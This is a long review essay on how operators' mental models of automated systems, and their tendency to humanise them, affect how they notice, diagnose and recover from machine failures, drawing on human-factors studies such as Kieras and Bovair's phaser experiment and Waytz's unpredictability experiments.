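# Mental Models in Human-Machine Teams: How Humanising a Machine Affects the Handling of Its Failures

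## Operators, mental models and machines treated as people

In human-machine teaming, people and automated systems split a task, take separate roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Examples include an airline pilot using an autopilot, a soldier directing a drone and an office worker handing a job to a software agent. The operator is the person who supervises, directs or works alongside the automated system and must act when it fails.

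How well operators act at that moment depends partly on their mental model of the system. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system functions, which they use to explain what it does and predict what it will do next. Nobody starts with a complete model, so people fill the gaps from what they already know, and they know other people best. Some writers on robots, AI and military automation therefore worry that operators who think of a machine as a kind of person may look for its mistakes where a person would make them.

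### The operator's job

Engineers call the operator's role supervisory control. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a review by the US National Academies with military uses in mind, repeats a 1976 formulation in which the human decides on the overall goals, monitors whether operations are normal, and diagnoses and intervenes when they are not. Recovery covers everything from noticing a failure to restoring safe operation. It also includes correcting one's expectations afterwards, which the 1976 formulation leaves out. An operator who restarts a system without learning why it stopped will probably meet the same failure again.

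Whether a machine belongs in a "team" is disputed. The National Academies committee starts from a standard definition in team research (two or more members with common goals, roles and interdependence) and sees no reason why every member must be human. The definition does exclude plain tools, such as a map, which is not a member of the squad however heavily a soldier relies on it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whom the committee quotes, objects that designers may be unable to deliver what "teammate" suggests and that the word could mislead users. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances". The committee keeps the metaphor but denies that it makes the machine equivalent to a person. In disaster response, for example, a dog or a drone can be an important part of the search without searching the way a human would. That seems right as a point about definitions, but it leaves open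 whether operators who hear the word "teammate" all day make the same distinction.

### Two trucks

Suppose an analyst supervises software that finds vehicles in aerial images. There are too many images to inspect them all, so she spot-checks. The software marks a truck under camouflage netting at the edge of a wood, which she can make out only after zooming in. She is impressed. An hour later, the software misses a plain truck in the open, on snow. She doesn't notice, because she never checks images that look easy to her. She assumes the software will get them right, as a person who could spot the first truck would.

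Her reasoning would be sound if she were judging a human colleague. People who can do the hard version of a visual task can nearly always do the easy version, and they mostly agree on which is which. The order of difficulty may be different for software. Its developers may have trained it on thousands of wooded scenes and hardly any snowy ones, which would make the netting easy for it and the snow hard. Her mistake is an example of human projection, the assumption that what is hard, easy or similar for people is so for the machine too.

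Real systems make errors with no obvious human counterpart. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a policy brief on military human-machine teaming, mentions an image of a turtle that an algorithm classified as a gun after somebody altered pixels in a way no human eye could see. This is an extreme case because the trickery was deliberate, whereas the error with the truck on snow can happen without an adversary.

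There is a compact way to write the analyst's mistake down. Bansal and colleagues, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), define a simple mental model as a function

$m: x \to \{T, F\}$

which gives, for each input $x$, whether the person trusts the AI to get it right. Now put beside it a second function, $c$, for whether the AI really does get $x$ right. The line between the cases where $c$ is true and those where it is false is the system's error boundary, and $m$ is the operator's guess at where that line runs. Where $m = T$ and $c = F$, an error gets past her (the truck on snow). Where $m = F$ and $c = T$, she spends time checking work that was fine. Some mismatch is inevitable, since people build $m$ from limited interaction with the system and have limited minds to build it with.

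This definition covers where a system fails but not why, and diagnosing a failure requires some idea of why. Suppose two analysts both know that the software misses trucks on snow. One thinks it gets careless with easy pictures. The other thinks it was trained on too few images of pale ground, so she also starts checking images of salt flats and white sand. Their $m$ was identical until they used the software on a new kind of terrain.

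Mental models also differ from trust. Konaev and colleagues define trust as the human's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to perform its tasks. Trust calibration is how closely that confidence matches what the system can really do. Poorly calibrated trust leads people either to leave a capable system unused or to rely on a system past its limits. But a person's trust can be well calibrated overall even when their mental model is bad. If the software finds ninety vehicles in every hundred and the analyst expects ninety, her trust is perfectly calibrated, but if all ten missed vehicles are on snow and she checks only woodland, she will catch none of them.

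### Humanising, and designs that invite it

Anthropomorphism, or humanising, means attributing human traits such as intentions, feelings or human-style reasoning to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives the most widely used definition, which is seeing human traits, motives or feelings behind a nonhuman agent's real or imagined behaviour. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) cites a review that found seven definitions across 57 studies. The most common practice was to give no definition, and some studies used the word for the robot's physical shape.

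That last usage confuses a robot's shape with humanising, which is something a person does. Axelsson and Shevlin therefore use "anthropomorphism" for what users perceive and "anthropomimesis" for what developers build in. A plainer name for anthropomimesis is human-like design. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make the same distinction and give examples of human-like features, such as names, voices, faces, emotional language and a program's use of "I" to refer to itself.

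Human-like design presumably usually encourages humanising, but either can occur without the other. Users may find an overdone imitation fake and recoil from it. *AI Automatons* (2025) points out that systems can also seem human-like when nobody intended it, for instance because they produce language, which until recently only people did. The analyst's software produces no language and has no name or voice; it only found a truck that a person would have needed a sharp eye to find.

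### "It wants to turn left"

People who work with machines talk about them as if they were alive. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) counts even ordinary phrases like "the model sees" and "the model decides" as human-like wording. Not everyone who uses such phrases believes that machines have minds.

A safety driver in a self-driving test car might say "it wants to turn left" and mean only that the wheel is moving left, and tighten her grip on it. She might also say the same words because she thinks the car has noticed something she hasn't and has a good reason to turn, and so let it. A belief about the machine guides her actions only in the second case.

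Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, give a harmless example of humanising a machine. A man lends a friend his jigsaw and warns him that it is "a bit temperamental". He is telling his friend to take care, and leaving him to find out how, rather than claiming that the saw has moods. If anything, the warning should improve the friend's mental model, since he now expects the saw to be unreliable. Damiano and Dumouchel accept that in many cases such talk leads people to really believe that the machine has mental states. The critics they argue against think the mistake becomes serious once the belief is entrenched or starts to motivate action.

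Psychologists disagree about what separates the two cases. Epley and his co-authors distinguish weak and strong forms of humanising, which differ only in how strongly people hold the belief and how much it affects their behaviour. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, argues that humanising doesn't depend on belief. She says people address a car or a computer as a partner in a conversation, usually when it obstructs them, and a moment later treat it as an object again, without any change in what they know about it. If Airenti is right, the analyst could plead with her software without any effect on which images she checks.

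So what operators call a machine is weak evidence of what they expect from it. Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, ask researchers to separate "mindless" from "mindful" humanising and to find ways of measuring each. Behaviour is probably a better measure for studying how operators handle failures, such as which images the analyst opens and when the driver takes the wheel.

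### The claim in four links

The claim that humanising a machine harms the handling of its failures tends to appear in one piece. Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, a commentary on military AI, reports the critics' view that human-like descriptions mislead operators into believing that AI understands the world as humans do, through intuition, perception, memory and so on. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) has a version for software that gives advice, in which human-like cues lead people to credit a system with more competence than it has. These are statements of a worry, and each packs several steps into a sentence. Kühne and Peter, in *Anthropomorphism in human–robot interactions* (2023), complain more generally that researchers have not properly separated what leads to humanising, the humanising itself, and what follows from it. Taken apart, the claim runs:

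1. Operators humanise the machine.
2. Humanising it makes them expect human-style reasoning from it.
3. That expectation is wrong where the machine fails.
4. The mistake makes them worse at detecting the failure, diagnosing it or recovering from it.

The story of the two trucks satisfies all four because its details were chosen to, and small changes would make it fail at least one. If the analyst had a nickname for the software but also a list of its known weak spots, she might humanise it without expecting it to perform like a person. If the snow were thick fog, a person would miss the truck too, so her human-style expectation would send her to the right images. If she were still wrong about snow but her office required a random check of one image in twenty, some of the missed trucks would turn up anyway.

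The fog case deserves some weight, because humanising a machine is often a decent way to predict it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose view Freire and colleagues summarise, held that the most effective way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals. By thinking "It is looking for trucks", the analyst can predict most of what the software will do on an ordinary day. For the claim to hold, the prediction only has to go wrong at the error boundary, where an operator most needs it.

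Johnson also warns that people may feel less responsible for a task when the interface is human-like, and that soldiers may grow attached to a machine and protect it even when this harms someone else. These effects could be real and serious even if every operator had a flawless mental model, so they don't support the four links.

### Wrong models that owe nothing to humanising

An operator's mental model of a machine can be wrong even if she doesn't humanise the machine. The analyst might skip the snow images because she believes that computers don't make mistakes, which is close to the opposite of treating the software as a person. Her model might have been accurate until last month's update moved the error boundary. Or she might have generalised from forty images, none of them snowy.

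Human projection is a borderline case of humanising. The analyst could judge difficulty by her own eyes simply because she has no other standard, without thinking that the software has a mind or reasons in any particular way. Whether this counts as humanising is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction affects the remedy. Removing a machine's name and voice would not help an operator whose only error is to assume that what looks easy to her is easy for the machine.

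Two claims therefore need separate support: that wrong mental models harm recovery, and that humanising a machine makes those models wrong. An accident in which an operator badly misjudged a machine supports the first. It supports the second only if there is also evidence that the operator wrongly expected the machine to behave as a person would, and did so because they treated it as a person.

### What each kind of evidence can show

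Engineers can test whether a machine fails where a person would not by giving the same images to the software and to people and comparing what each misses. The rest of the claim, which concerns operators, is harder to test.

Theory can explain why and under what conditions humanising a machine might shape operators' expectations, but not how often it does. Interviews and surveys give the most direct evidence of whether operators humanise machines at all, because they record how people describe them. But those descriptions may be figures of speech, and they may not match how operators treat the machine. An operator may tick "it has intentions" on a form and never act on the idea, or laugh at the question and still routinely treat the machine as if it had human limits.

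Controlled experiments are the best tool for questions of cause. Researchers can randomly assign people to a system with or without human-like features, keep its errors the same and compare what people do. They can also ask people to predict which cases a system will get wrong. However, experimenters control the system's design but not whether people humanise it. If people behave the same way with a named system as with an unnamed one, humanising may make no difference, or the name may not have led anyone to humanise the system.

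Simulated missions give up some of that control for realism. A crew works with a synthetic teammate, which is a software agent (or an experimenter posing as one) in a role that a person would otherwise fill. The researchers make the teammate fail at planned times and observe how the team recovers. If they measure humanising but don't vary it, a correlation with performance is hard to interpret, because a crew's experience of the failures may change how it talks about the machine.

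Accident reports show that operators' wrong expectations can matter when lives are at stake. Investigators can often reconstruct what an operator expected, but less often where the expectation came from. The reports also leave out operators whose wrong expectations did no harm. Incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, are mainly evidence about how operators diagnose failures. An operator can ask the agent what went wrong and may treat its reply like a colleague's account. These are single cases, usually without a comparison.

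Suitably designed trials of remedies can test both claims. If training people on the error boundary improves recovery, that is good evidence that their earlier mental models were harmful. To show that humanising caused the harm, a trial would have to reduce it without changing anything else the operators know about the machine.

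## How a mental model guides oversight and recovery

The psychologist Kenneth Craik argued in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before acting. An operator without such a model would have to test ideas on the real machine, and would often find out too late which ones were bad. Craik compared this use of mental models to engineering. Shipbuilders designed the Queen Mary with the help of a model in a tank because it was cheaper than experimenting with liners, and engineers don't choose a bridge design by building each candidate and sending a train over it.

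### What people use mental models for

By the 1980s researchers in several fields were using the phrase "mental model", mostly without defining it. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) proposed defining it by what people use it for: to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, to explain how it works and what it is doing now, and to predict what it will do next. They admit that this comes close to the empty claim that people must know something to do their jobs. But a mental model can be good for one of these uses and poor for another. The analyst from the two-trucks example might describe her vehicle-finding software perfectly, down to the menus, and still be unable to predict any of its errors.

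People's mental models of devices are usually poor. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman (1983) watched experienced users of pocket calculators think aloud as they did sums. He concluded that their models are incomplete, that people forget details and mix up similar machines, and that they have little ability to "run" a model in their heads to see what would happen. His users pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on calculators that didn't need clearing. Norman thought this quite sensible, since it gave them one rule for every calculator and took almost no effort. Their doubts could also make much more work for them, as when one woman wrote her partial results on paper because she wasn't sure which button would wipe the calculator's memory.

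These users knew that their models were shaky and took precautions. Somebody who is confident in an equally bad model has no reason to.

### The phaser bank

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested how much a good model helps people operate a device, including when something breaks. The device was a small control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four indicator lights, and the task was to make one of the lights flash. One group of twenty people learned the operating procedures by rote. Another twenty, the model group, first studied a diagram of the system behind the panel, which the researchers presented as the control for the "phasers", a ray gun on the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flows from the ship to a booster, then to two energy stores called accumulators, and then from whichever accumulator the operator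 selects to the phasers. After passing a quiz on this, the model group had the same training as the rote group in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

The model group took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group. Over three tests, the last a week later, the model group responded correctly 80% of the time and the rote group 67%. The model group also noticed pointless steps in the procedures. A week later, they were taking 48% of the available shortcuts, compared with 16% for the rote group. But the explanation took 19 minutes to learn and saved less than 13 minutes of training, so it was not worth learning for anyone who would never use the device again.

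The results for malfunctions were more mixed. Averaged over the eight faults, the model group got 59% right after a week and the rote group 51%. When the secondary accumulator failed, everyone in the model group responded correctly, compared with 63% of the rote group. But when the phasers failed, 11% of the model group and 21% of the rote group got it right. In that case the main accumulator's light was on, which meant power was getting that far and there was no point in trying the other accumulator. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. They had apparently reduced the malfunction procedures to the single rule of trying the other accumulator before giving up.

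The model group also reported a hopeless fault without having pressed the firing button far more often than the rote group did. This mistake accounted for 28% of the model group's errors and 5% of the rote group's, or roughly 49 cases against 15. Kieras and Bovair conclude that knowing how a device works can make some parts of performance worse. A plausible explanation is that the habit behind the shortcuts, reading the lights and skipping steps, also led people to report a working device as hopeless.

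In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. On the first malfunction, the five who hadn't seen the diagram averaged 47 actions, compared with 10 for the five who had. By their third run through the faults, the people without the diagram needed no more actions than the others. So the model helped most with unfamiliar faults, which matters because an operator in an emergency may get only one attempt. Three of the five people without the diagram also suspected the experimenters of tricking them or changing the rules. With no mechanism to reason from, they looked for intentions, though they attributed these to the experimenters rather than the machine.

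The diagram came with a lot of other material, and Kieras (1984) tested the parts separately in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. People who knew which control governed which path of power needed 6.3 actions on average to work out a procedure, whether or not they had also read the *Star Trek* story. People who read the story and the imaginary physics of phasers, but learned nothing about the controls, needed 17.7. People who were told nothing needed 24.3. The difference between these last two groups may be due to chance, since each had five people. Rouse and Morris draw a similar lesson from studies of factory process control and electronics repair, in which teaching people the underlying theory did not improve their performance and sometimes made it worse.

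This suggests that a general course on how neural networks learn would help the analyst little. She needs facts she can act on, such as "it was trained on few snowy scenes, so check those". How far the result applies to her software is uncertain, because the phaser bank had only a few parts and a correct diagram. Norman distinguishes the model in a user's head from the accurate one that designers draw up for teaching. For software that learned its task from examples, the designers may have no such accurate model to teach.

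### Through a failure, step by step

Suppose snow has fallen and the analyst's software has begun to miss trucks. Her mental model of the software affects her actions long before she finds out about the misses.

At the start of her shift, she **anticipates** where the software is likely to have trouble and sets aside time for it. If she wrongly expects it to struggle with trees, she has planned her time badly before the first error occurs.

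An operator's mental model also guides where she looks as she monitors the results. But Rouse and Morris point out that predicting a system requires knowing both its present state and how one state leads to another. An operator with an excellent model can still miss a failure because she misread the display. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that the operator's mental model was wrong, although people often treat it as proof.

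An operator notices a failure when what she sees differs from what she expected. For example, the software might report no vehicles on a snowy road. If she has no particular expectation, or assumes that nobody drives in snow, the result looks fine to her even if the software has missed some vehicles. A wrong mental model can also lead her to mistake normal behaviour for a fault.

A mental model guides diagnosis when the same symptom can have several causes. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an invented case in which an AI system recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers and a controller can't make sense of a recommendation. The paper gives two possible causes. Either the data lie at the edge of the conditions the system was designed for, or the system's output keeps flipping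 in response to tiny changes in its input. A controller who thinks of the system as an overworked colleague might try to send it less traffic, which would not address either cause.

**Intervene.** Before the analyst chooses an action, she has to predict its effect. If she thinks the software was careless, she may run the image through it again. A colleague might well spot the truck on a second look, but most image-recognition software will give the same answer to the same image however often she runs it.

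**Restore.** She then has to decide how much of the work to hand back to the software. If she thinks the miss was a fluke, she will hand back everything, including the snowy scenes. If she decides the software is broken, she will do all the images by hand, even the many it would have got right. The second mistake is like that of the people who gave up on the phasers without pressing the button.

After a machine fails, its operator should correct her expectations of it. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, reports that some researchers think mental models change gradually, while others think they change in spurts, only when a person encounters a model that can replace the old one. Wrong ideas can survive instruction. Rouse and Morris cite studies in which students still believed that a moving object must have a force behind it after college physics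 courses had taught them otherwise, perhaps because everyday life rarely contradicts the belief.

Operators don't go through these steps in strict order. An intervention is often a test of the diagnosis, and if it fails, the operator goes back a step. A wrong diagnosis therefore does less harm when there is time for a second attempt.

### Surprises and takeovers

Sometimes an operator first suspects that her mental model is wrong when the machine does something unexpected. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who studied airline cockpits, called such events automation surprises. Suppose an autopilot switches to a mode in which the altitude setting has no effect. A minute later the pilot sets a new altitude and expects the aircraft to level off there, but it keeps climbing. Nothing has broken, and the designers may even have intended this behaviour. Either the pilot didn't know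 what makes the autopilot change modes, or she knew but didn't notice that it had.

Humanising the autopilot could make this worse. A human co-pilot would normally mention a change of plan, and a pilot who unthinkingly expects the autopilot to do the same may take its silence as a sign that nothing has changed. But she might also miss the change because the indicator is small.

The harm a surprise does depends largely on how quickly the operator can take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation tends to leave people badly prepared to do so. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including stepping in when the automation fails. By then the operator may not have controlled the system by hand for months and has not been following its state closely. Controlling the system is also harder than usual because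 something has gone wrong.

One remedy would be to keep operators in practice. Rouse and Morris describe a 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens in which people who had trained by controlling a system manually were better at detecting failures in the automated version than people who had trained only by watching it. This was probably because they had learned which signs to look for. The rest of the evidence in the review is less encouraging. In an earlier driving study, people were no better at judging whether a driver was ready for a difficult manoeuvre when they were driving than when they were watching somebody else drive.

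### Twenty checks

When the software's errors cluster in certain kinds of image, a mental model helps the analyst choose which images to check. If the errors were spread evenly, there would be no error boundary worth learning, and she would only need to know how many images to check. Larwood and colleagues advise designers to look for clusters by measuring accuracy separately for each kind of case and checking whether the unacceptable outputs follow a persistent pattern.

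Suppose the software processes 100 images, of which 20 show snow. It makes ten errors, all on snowy images. The analyst has time to check 20 images, and she recognises any error in an image she opens.

| Images she checks | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 snowy scenes | 10 | 0 |
| 20 at random | 2 on average | 8 on average |
| 20 scenes without snow | 0 | 10 |

The analyst does the same amount of work in all three cases, but in the last row she does worse than someone who knows nothing about the software and picks images at random.

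A mental model can be useful here without being very good. Half of the snowy images contain an error, so if $s$ of her checks fall on snowy images, she will catch $s/2$ errors on average. If she chose her twenty checks at random, an average of four would fall on snowy images. A model is better than none if it leads her to check more than four, and worse if fewer. Humanising the machine therefore does harm at this step only if it makes her check snowy images less often than chance would. An expectation borrowed from people would help a lot if it happened to lead her to half of the snowy images.

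The confident wrong model has a second cost. An analyst who checks at random will find at least one error in about nine batches out of ten:

$1 - \binom{80}{10} / \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.90$

Every error she finds will be on snow, so after a few batches she has a good chance of noticing the pattern. The analyst who checks only snowless scenes finds no errors, so the software seems flawless to her, and she will probably trust it more over time.

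It therefore makes sense for her to hedge, as Norman's calculator users did. Suppose she picks 15 images using her mental model and the other five at random from what remains. If her model is right, hedging makes her miss two or three more errors per batch. If it is completely wrong, the random picks give her an almost even chance of finding an error in each batch.

Real boundaries are messier than this one and may depend on several conditions at once. The operator also doesn't know how many errors there are. Whether people can learn a boundary from experience has to be tested experimentally.

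### When a team shares a model

In a team, each member also needs some idea of what the others know and will do. Team members have a shared mental model when they understand the task and each other's roles in similar ways. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, research on human teams has linked better shared models to better performance, and the usual explanation is that teammates can then predict each other's needs. If the analyst and her colleague both know that he takes the snowy scenes, she can pass them to him without discussion.

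However, a shared mental model can be wrong. If two analysts both mistakenly believe that snowy images are easy for the machine, neither will open those images, and they will catch fewer errors than if they had disagreed.

The review argues that in teams of people and machines, the people need a model of the machine and the machine needs a model of the people. It is not obvious what the second requirement means. On a modest reading, the software stores a representation of the task and its user that is good enough to generate predictions. For example, software that logs which images the analyst opens could predict that she will skip the snowy ones, and could then move those to the top of her queue. This would be useful, though it is a thin mental model by Rouse and Morris's definition because it predicts without explaining much. The software wouldn't need to understand snow or reason about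 trucks as she does.

The phrase "share a mental model" may encourage humanising. An analyst who hears it used of her and the software could easily conclude that the software finds the same images difficult as she does, the mistake she made with the two trucks. The review also finds that researchers use inconsistent terms and lack effective ways to measure shared models between people and machines. A narrower claim would be easier to check, such as that the analyst and the software agree about which images she will open.

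## Why people humanise machines, and how many do

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo defined humanising in 2007 and proposed three factors that explain when people do it. The first is how readily knowledge about people comes to mind. The other two are motives: the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, and the wish for company.

### Knowledge, prediction and company

People rely on their knowledge of other people most when they know little about the thing they are dealing with. Young children, for example, humanise animals freely, but do it less as they learn about them. A face or a voice also brings knowledge of people to mind more easily.

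Chatbots give similar cues in words. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted the human-like features of ChatGPT's replies into 17 kinds, including apologies, enthusiasm and talk of its own thinking. They coded generously, counting "I see" as a reference to having a body and including even some disclaimers. Their catalogue of cues is useful, but it can't show how common the cues are, because they found half of the 2,000 logged replies by searching for words like "I" and "you".

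The second factor, the need to know what a machine will do next, matters most for operators. An operator who has no technical account of the machine can at least ask what she would do in its place. The desire for company also plays a part. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reviews studies in which lonely people humanised pets and gadgets more than other people did. In one experiment, making people feel lonely led them to describe their pets as more human-like.

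The two motives may produce different kinds of humanising. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, propose that the wish to predict draws attention to a thing's agency (its capacity to plan and act), while the wish for company draws attention to its capacity to feel. If so, an operator who struggles to predict a drone would think about its plans, while a lonely operator would think about its moods. Only thinking about its plans would much affect where the operator expects errors. The distinction may be slight in practice, since earlier studies found that people who credit something with one capacity tend to credit it with the other.

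Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, applies the theory to soldiers. He expects them to humanise machines most when they badly need to understand them, when their survival depends on the team's cohesion, or when they feel alone. The last two conditions conflict, because a soldier in a close-knit squad has plenty of human company. Loneliness, the theory's third factor, seems to apply better to somebody minding a drone alone on a night shift.

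The theory also gives a reason to expect trained operators to humanise machines less. Waytz and colleagues note that people who want to understand a thing may use a more fitting idea instead of humanising it, if the thing brings one to mind. For example, a mechanic who recognises the rattle of a loose belt does not need to call the engine moody. Most participants in Waytz and colleagues' experiments were students, who first encountered the machines in the laboratory.

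### Machines that misbehave

If people humanise things in order to predict them, they should do it more with things that are hard to predict. Waytz and colleagues first asked students about their own computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers gave them more trouble were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have "a mind of its own" (a correlation of 0.52). Among another 63, those who had more trouble were more inclined to say that the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34). These correlations have other possible explanations, such as that people who know little about computers might both run into more problems and talk about computers this way.

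The next four studies were experiments. In the first, people read about 30 gadgets, such as an alarm clock on wheels. In one version, the owner could program the clock either to run away or to jump on her when she pressed snooze. In the other, the clock did one or the other, and she could not choose which. Participants then rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally. The second experiment repeated this in a brain scanner, but asked only how far each gadget had a mind of its own. In the third, museum visitors used a computer to ask a robot ten yes-or-no questions. In the fourth, students watched videos of a household robot, and some earned a dollar for each correct guess about what it would do next.

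| What differed | People | Humanising when the machine was less predictable, or the viewer had to predict it | Humanising in the comparison condition | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets described as unpredictable or predictable | 32 | 2.02 | 1.69 | 1–7 |
| Nearly the same gadgets, rated in a scanner | 23 | 2.73 | 1.58 | 1–5 |
| Robot that said yes half the time, or gave mostly one answer | 55 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) | 1–5 |
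| Payment for predicting a robot, or no task | 63 | 2.20 | 1.65 | 1–7 |

People humanised the unpredictable gadgets more in every comparison, but the ratings were low. On these scales 1 means "not at all", and every average from outside the scanner is closer to 1 than to the midpoint. Four of the 23 people in the scanner gave every gadget the lowest possible rating. So unpredictability seems to move people from hardly humanising a machine to humanising it slightly.

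The robot experiment is the weakest of the four. The robot that said yes half the time scored clearly higher than the one that mostly said no, but its lead over the one that mostly said yes could be due to chance. The payment experiment comes closest to an operator's job, because everybody watched the same robot and differed only in their need to predict it. It also helps to rule out the explanation that erratic behaviour simply reminds viewers of humans.

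The scanner study examined whether people are speaking figuratively when they say that a gadget has a mind. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region at the front of the brain that is also active when people think about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues conclude that such talk "may not be mere metaphor". But they acknowledge that the same region has other jobs, including processing prediction errors, which unpredictable gadgets might also cause. They answer that it was active together with other regions involved in thinking about minds. This evidence is suggestive at best, especially as the participants were answering a question about minds at the time.

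So a failure may itself prompt humanising. That complicates the claim that humanising harms recovery, because operators who had seen the most failures would tend to humanise the machine most, and humanising could then be linked to poor results even if it did no harm. An operator who starts to think of a machine as stubborn only after it fails can't have missed the failure because she thought of it that way, though she may go on to misdiagnose it. A failure can also prompt humanising only if the operator notices it. When the analyst's software missed the truck on snow, the error didn't make the software seem unpredictable to her, because she never found out about it.

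Loss of control may have a similar effect. In an earlier experiment by Barrett and Johnson, described by Waytz and colleagues, people who could not control some moving marbles talked about them as if they had intentions more than people who could. Operators who supervise automation often lack control in the same way. However, the experiment measured this by counting words, and people without control may have had more to say.

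The last study was about what people gain from humanising. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, the alarm clock and some moving shapes. They were told to think of two of these as if they had human minds and to describe the other two objectively. They felt that they understood and could predict the humanised ones better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the study did not test whether their predictions were accurate.

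Of the six results, this is the most worrying for anyone who has to diagnose a fault, because an operator who feels she understands why the machine failed has less reason to keep looking for the cause. However, humanising the clock was compared only with describing its movements, without saying what lay behind them. An explanation of its motor and timer might have left people feeling even better informed.

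### Manners without beliefs

Some researchers think that people treat machines socially without humanising them. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon argue that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, while knowing that computers have no feelings. People are polite to computers, return their favours, and rate a television set's programmes more highly if the set is labelled a specialist. Nass and Moon say that humanising can't explain these results.

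In the politeness study, people who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating than when they answered elsewhere. In *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (1996), Nass and two colleagues found that participants who expected to be evaluated jointly with the computer conformed more to its suggestions than those who expected to be judged alone, and saw it as more like themselves.

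If that result holds for operators, an operator could defer too much to a machine without any false beliefs about its mind. Telling her that it isn't a person would then do little good, since she already knows. Under the three-factor theory, by contrast, an operator who knows the machine better should rely less on comparing it to a person. The two accounts imply different remedies, although each could be right about different operators, or about the same operator at different times.

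People don't apply all of their social behaviour to computers. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz had people hold a text conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room did much more to establish a relationship than those who knew it was a program. Somebody who softens her criticism of a computer might also be slow to overrule it, but politeness on a questionnaire is weak evidence that she would leave a faulty autopilot engaged.

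### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating some systems as if they had beliefs and goals, but he did not think this was always the best way to predict them. He distinguished three approaches, which he called stances. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. This works in principle for anything, but would take far too long to be useful for predicting a computer's next output. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, as most people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent and expects it to act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer, whose opponent does best to assume that it will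 find the good moves.

The quicker stances rely on more assumptions. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the machine is working as designed, and someone taking the intentional stance also assumes that the design produces sensible behaviour. If the chess computer overheats, its opponent will learn nothing by thinking about its strategy and has to ask how it is built.

This would explain why predicting a machine's behaviour from goals works when the machine is working normally but goes wrong when it fails, though the explanation fits less closely than it seems to.

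The intentional stance can help people predict what a machine will do during some malfunctions. Suppose an aircraft's altimeter sticks at 3,000 feet while the autopilot is set to hold 5,000. A pilot who thinks "it believes we're too low" will correctly predict that the aircraft will keep climbing. She has to find out from her other instruments that the altimeter is stuck, but once she knows, thinking about what the autopilot believes is probably the fastest way to work out what will happen next.

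Also, many failures of learned software are not malfunctions. Nothing broke when the analyst's software missed the truck on snow. The design stance would not have helped her either, since the designers meant the software to find trucks on any background. She needed to know that its training data included few snowy scenes. "How it is built" has to include that history, which a circuit diagram doesn't show.

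The intentional stance also assumes a rational agent, which is not the same as a human one. A rational truck-finder with a clear view of both trucks would presumably find both. The expectation that it will find netting hard and snow easy comes from human eyesight, and Dennett's stance doesn't require it. An operator could think in terms of the software's goals without assuming which images it gets wrong. The stances are therefore most useful for explaining bad diagnoses after an obvious breakdown, and they do little to explain why someone would check the wrong images beforehand.

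### The argument about soldiers

Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, argue that armed forces should use humanising. They distinguish "hot" situations, such as combat, from "cold" ones, such as planning or analysing intelligence at a desk. A soldier under fire beside an unmanned vehicle has little attention for a display, but she may be able to tell from the vehicle's movements what it is about to do. Drivers already do this with each other's cars. Because self-driving cars learn partly from recordings of human drivers, Cappuccio and colleagues think the cars' movements could carry similar signals. Without such signals, soldiers driving in convoy with unmanned trucks might find it harder to coordinate.

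They also deny that soldiers who respond to a robot this way are confused. A soldier can react to it as if it were alive while knowing it is a machine, much as people see a driver's impatience in the movement of a car without thinking the car has feelings. They expect humanising to have little effect in cold situations. On this view, the analyst at her desk is fairly safe from it, and her mistake about the trucks would count as plain human projection.

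This is a good argument for humanising machines that work, but it is less informative about what happens when they fail. A vehicle that learned from human drivers may slow down smoothly for a shadow, just as a human driver would for a child. The soldiers behind it would then start looking for a child. Such signals would be safe only if they tracked what the software was responding to, including when the software was wrong about it.

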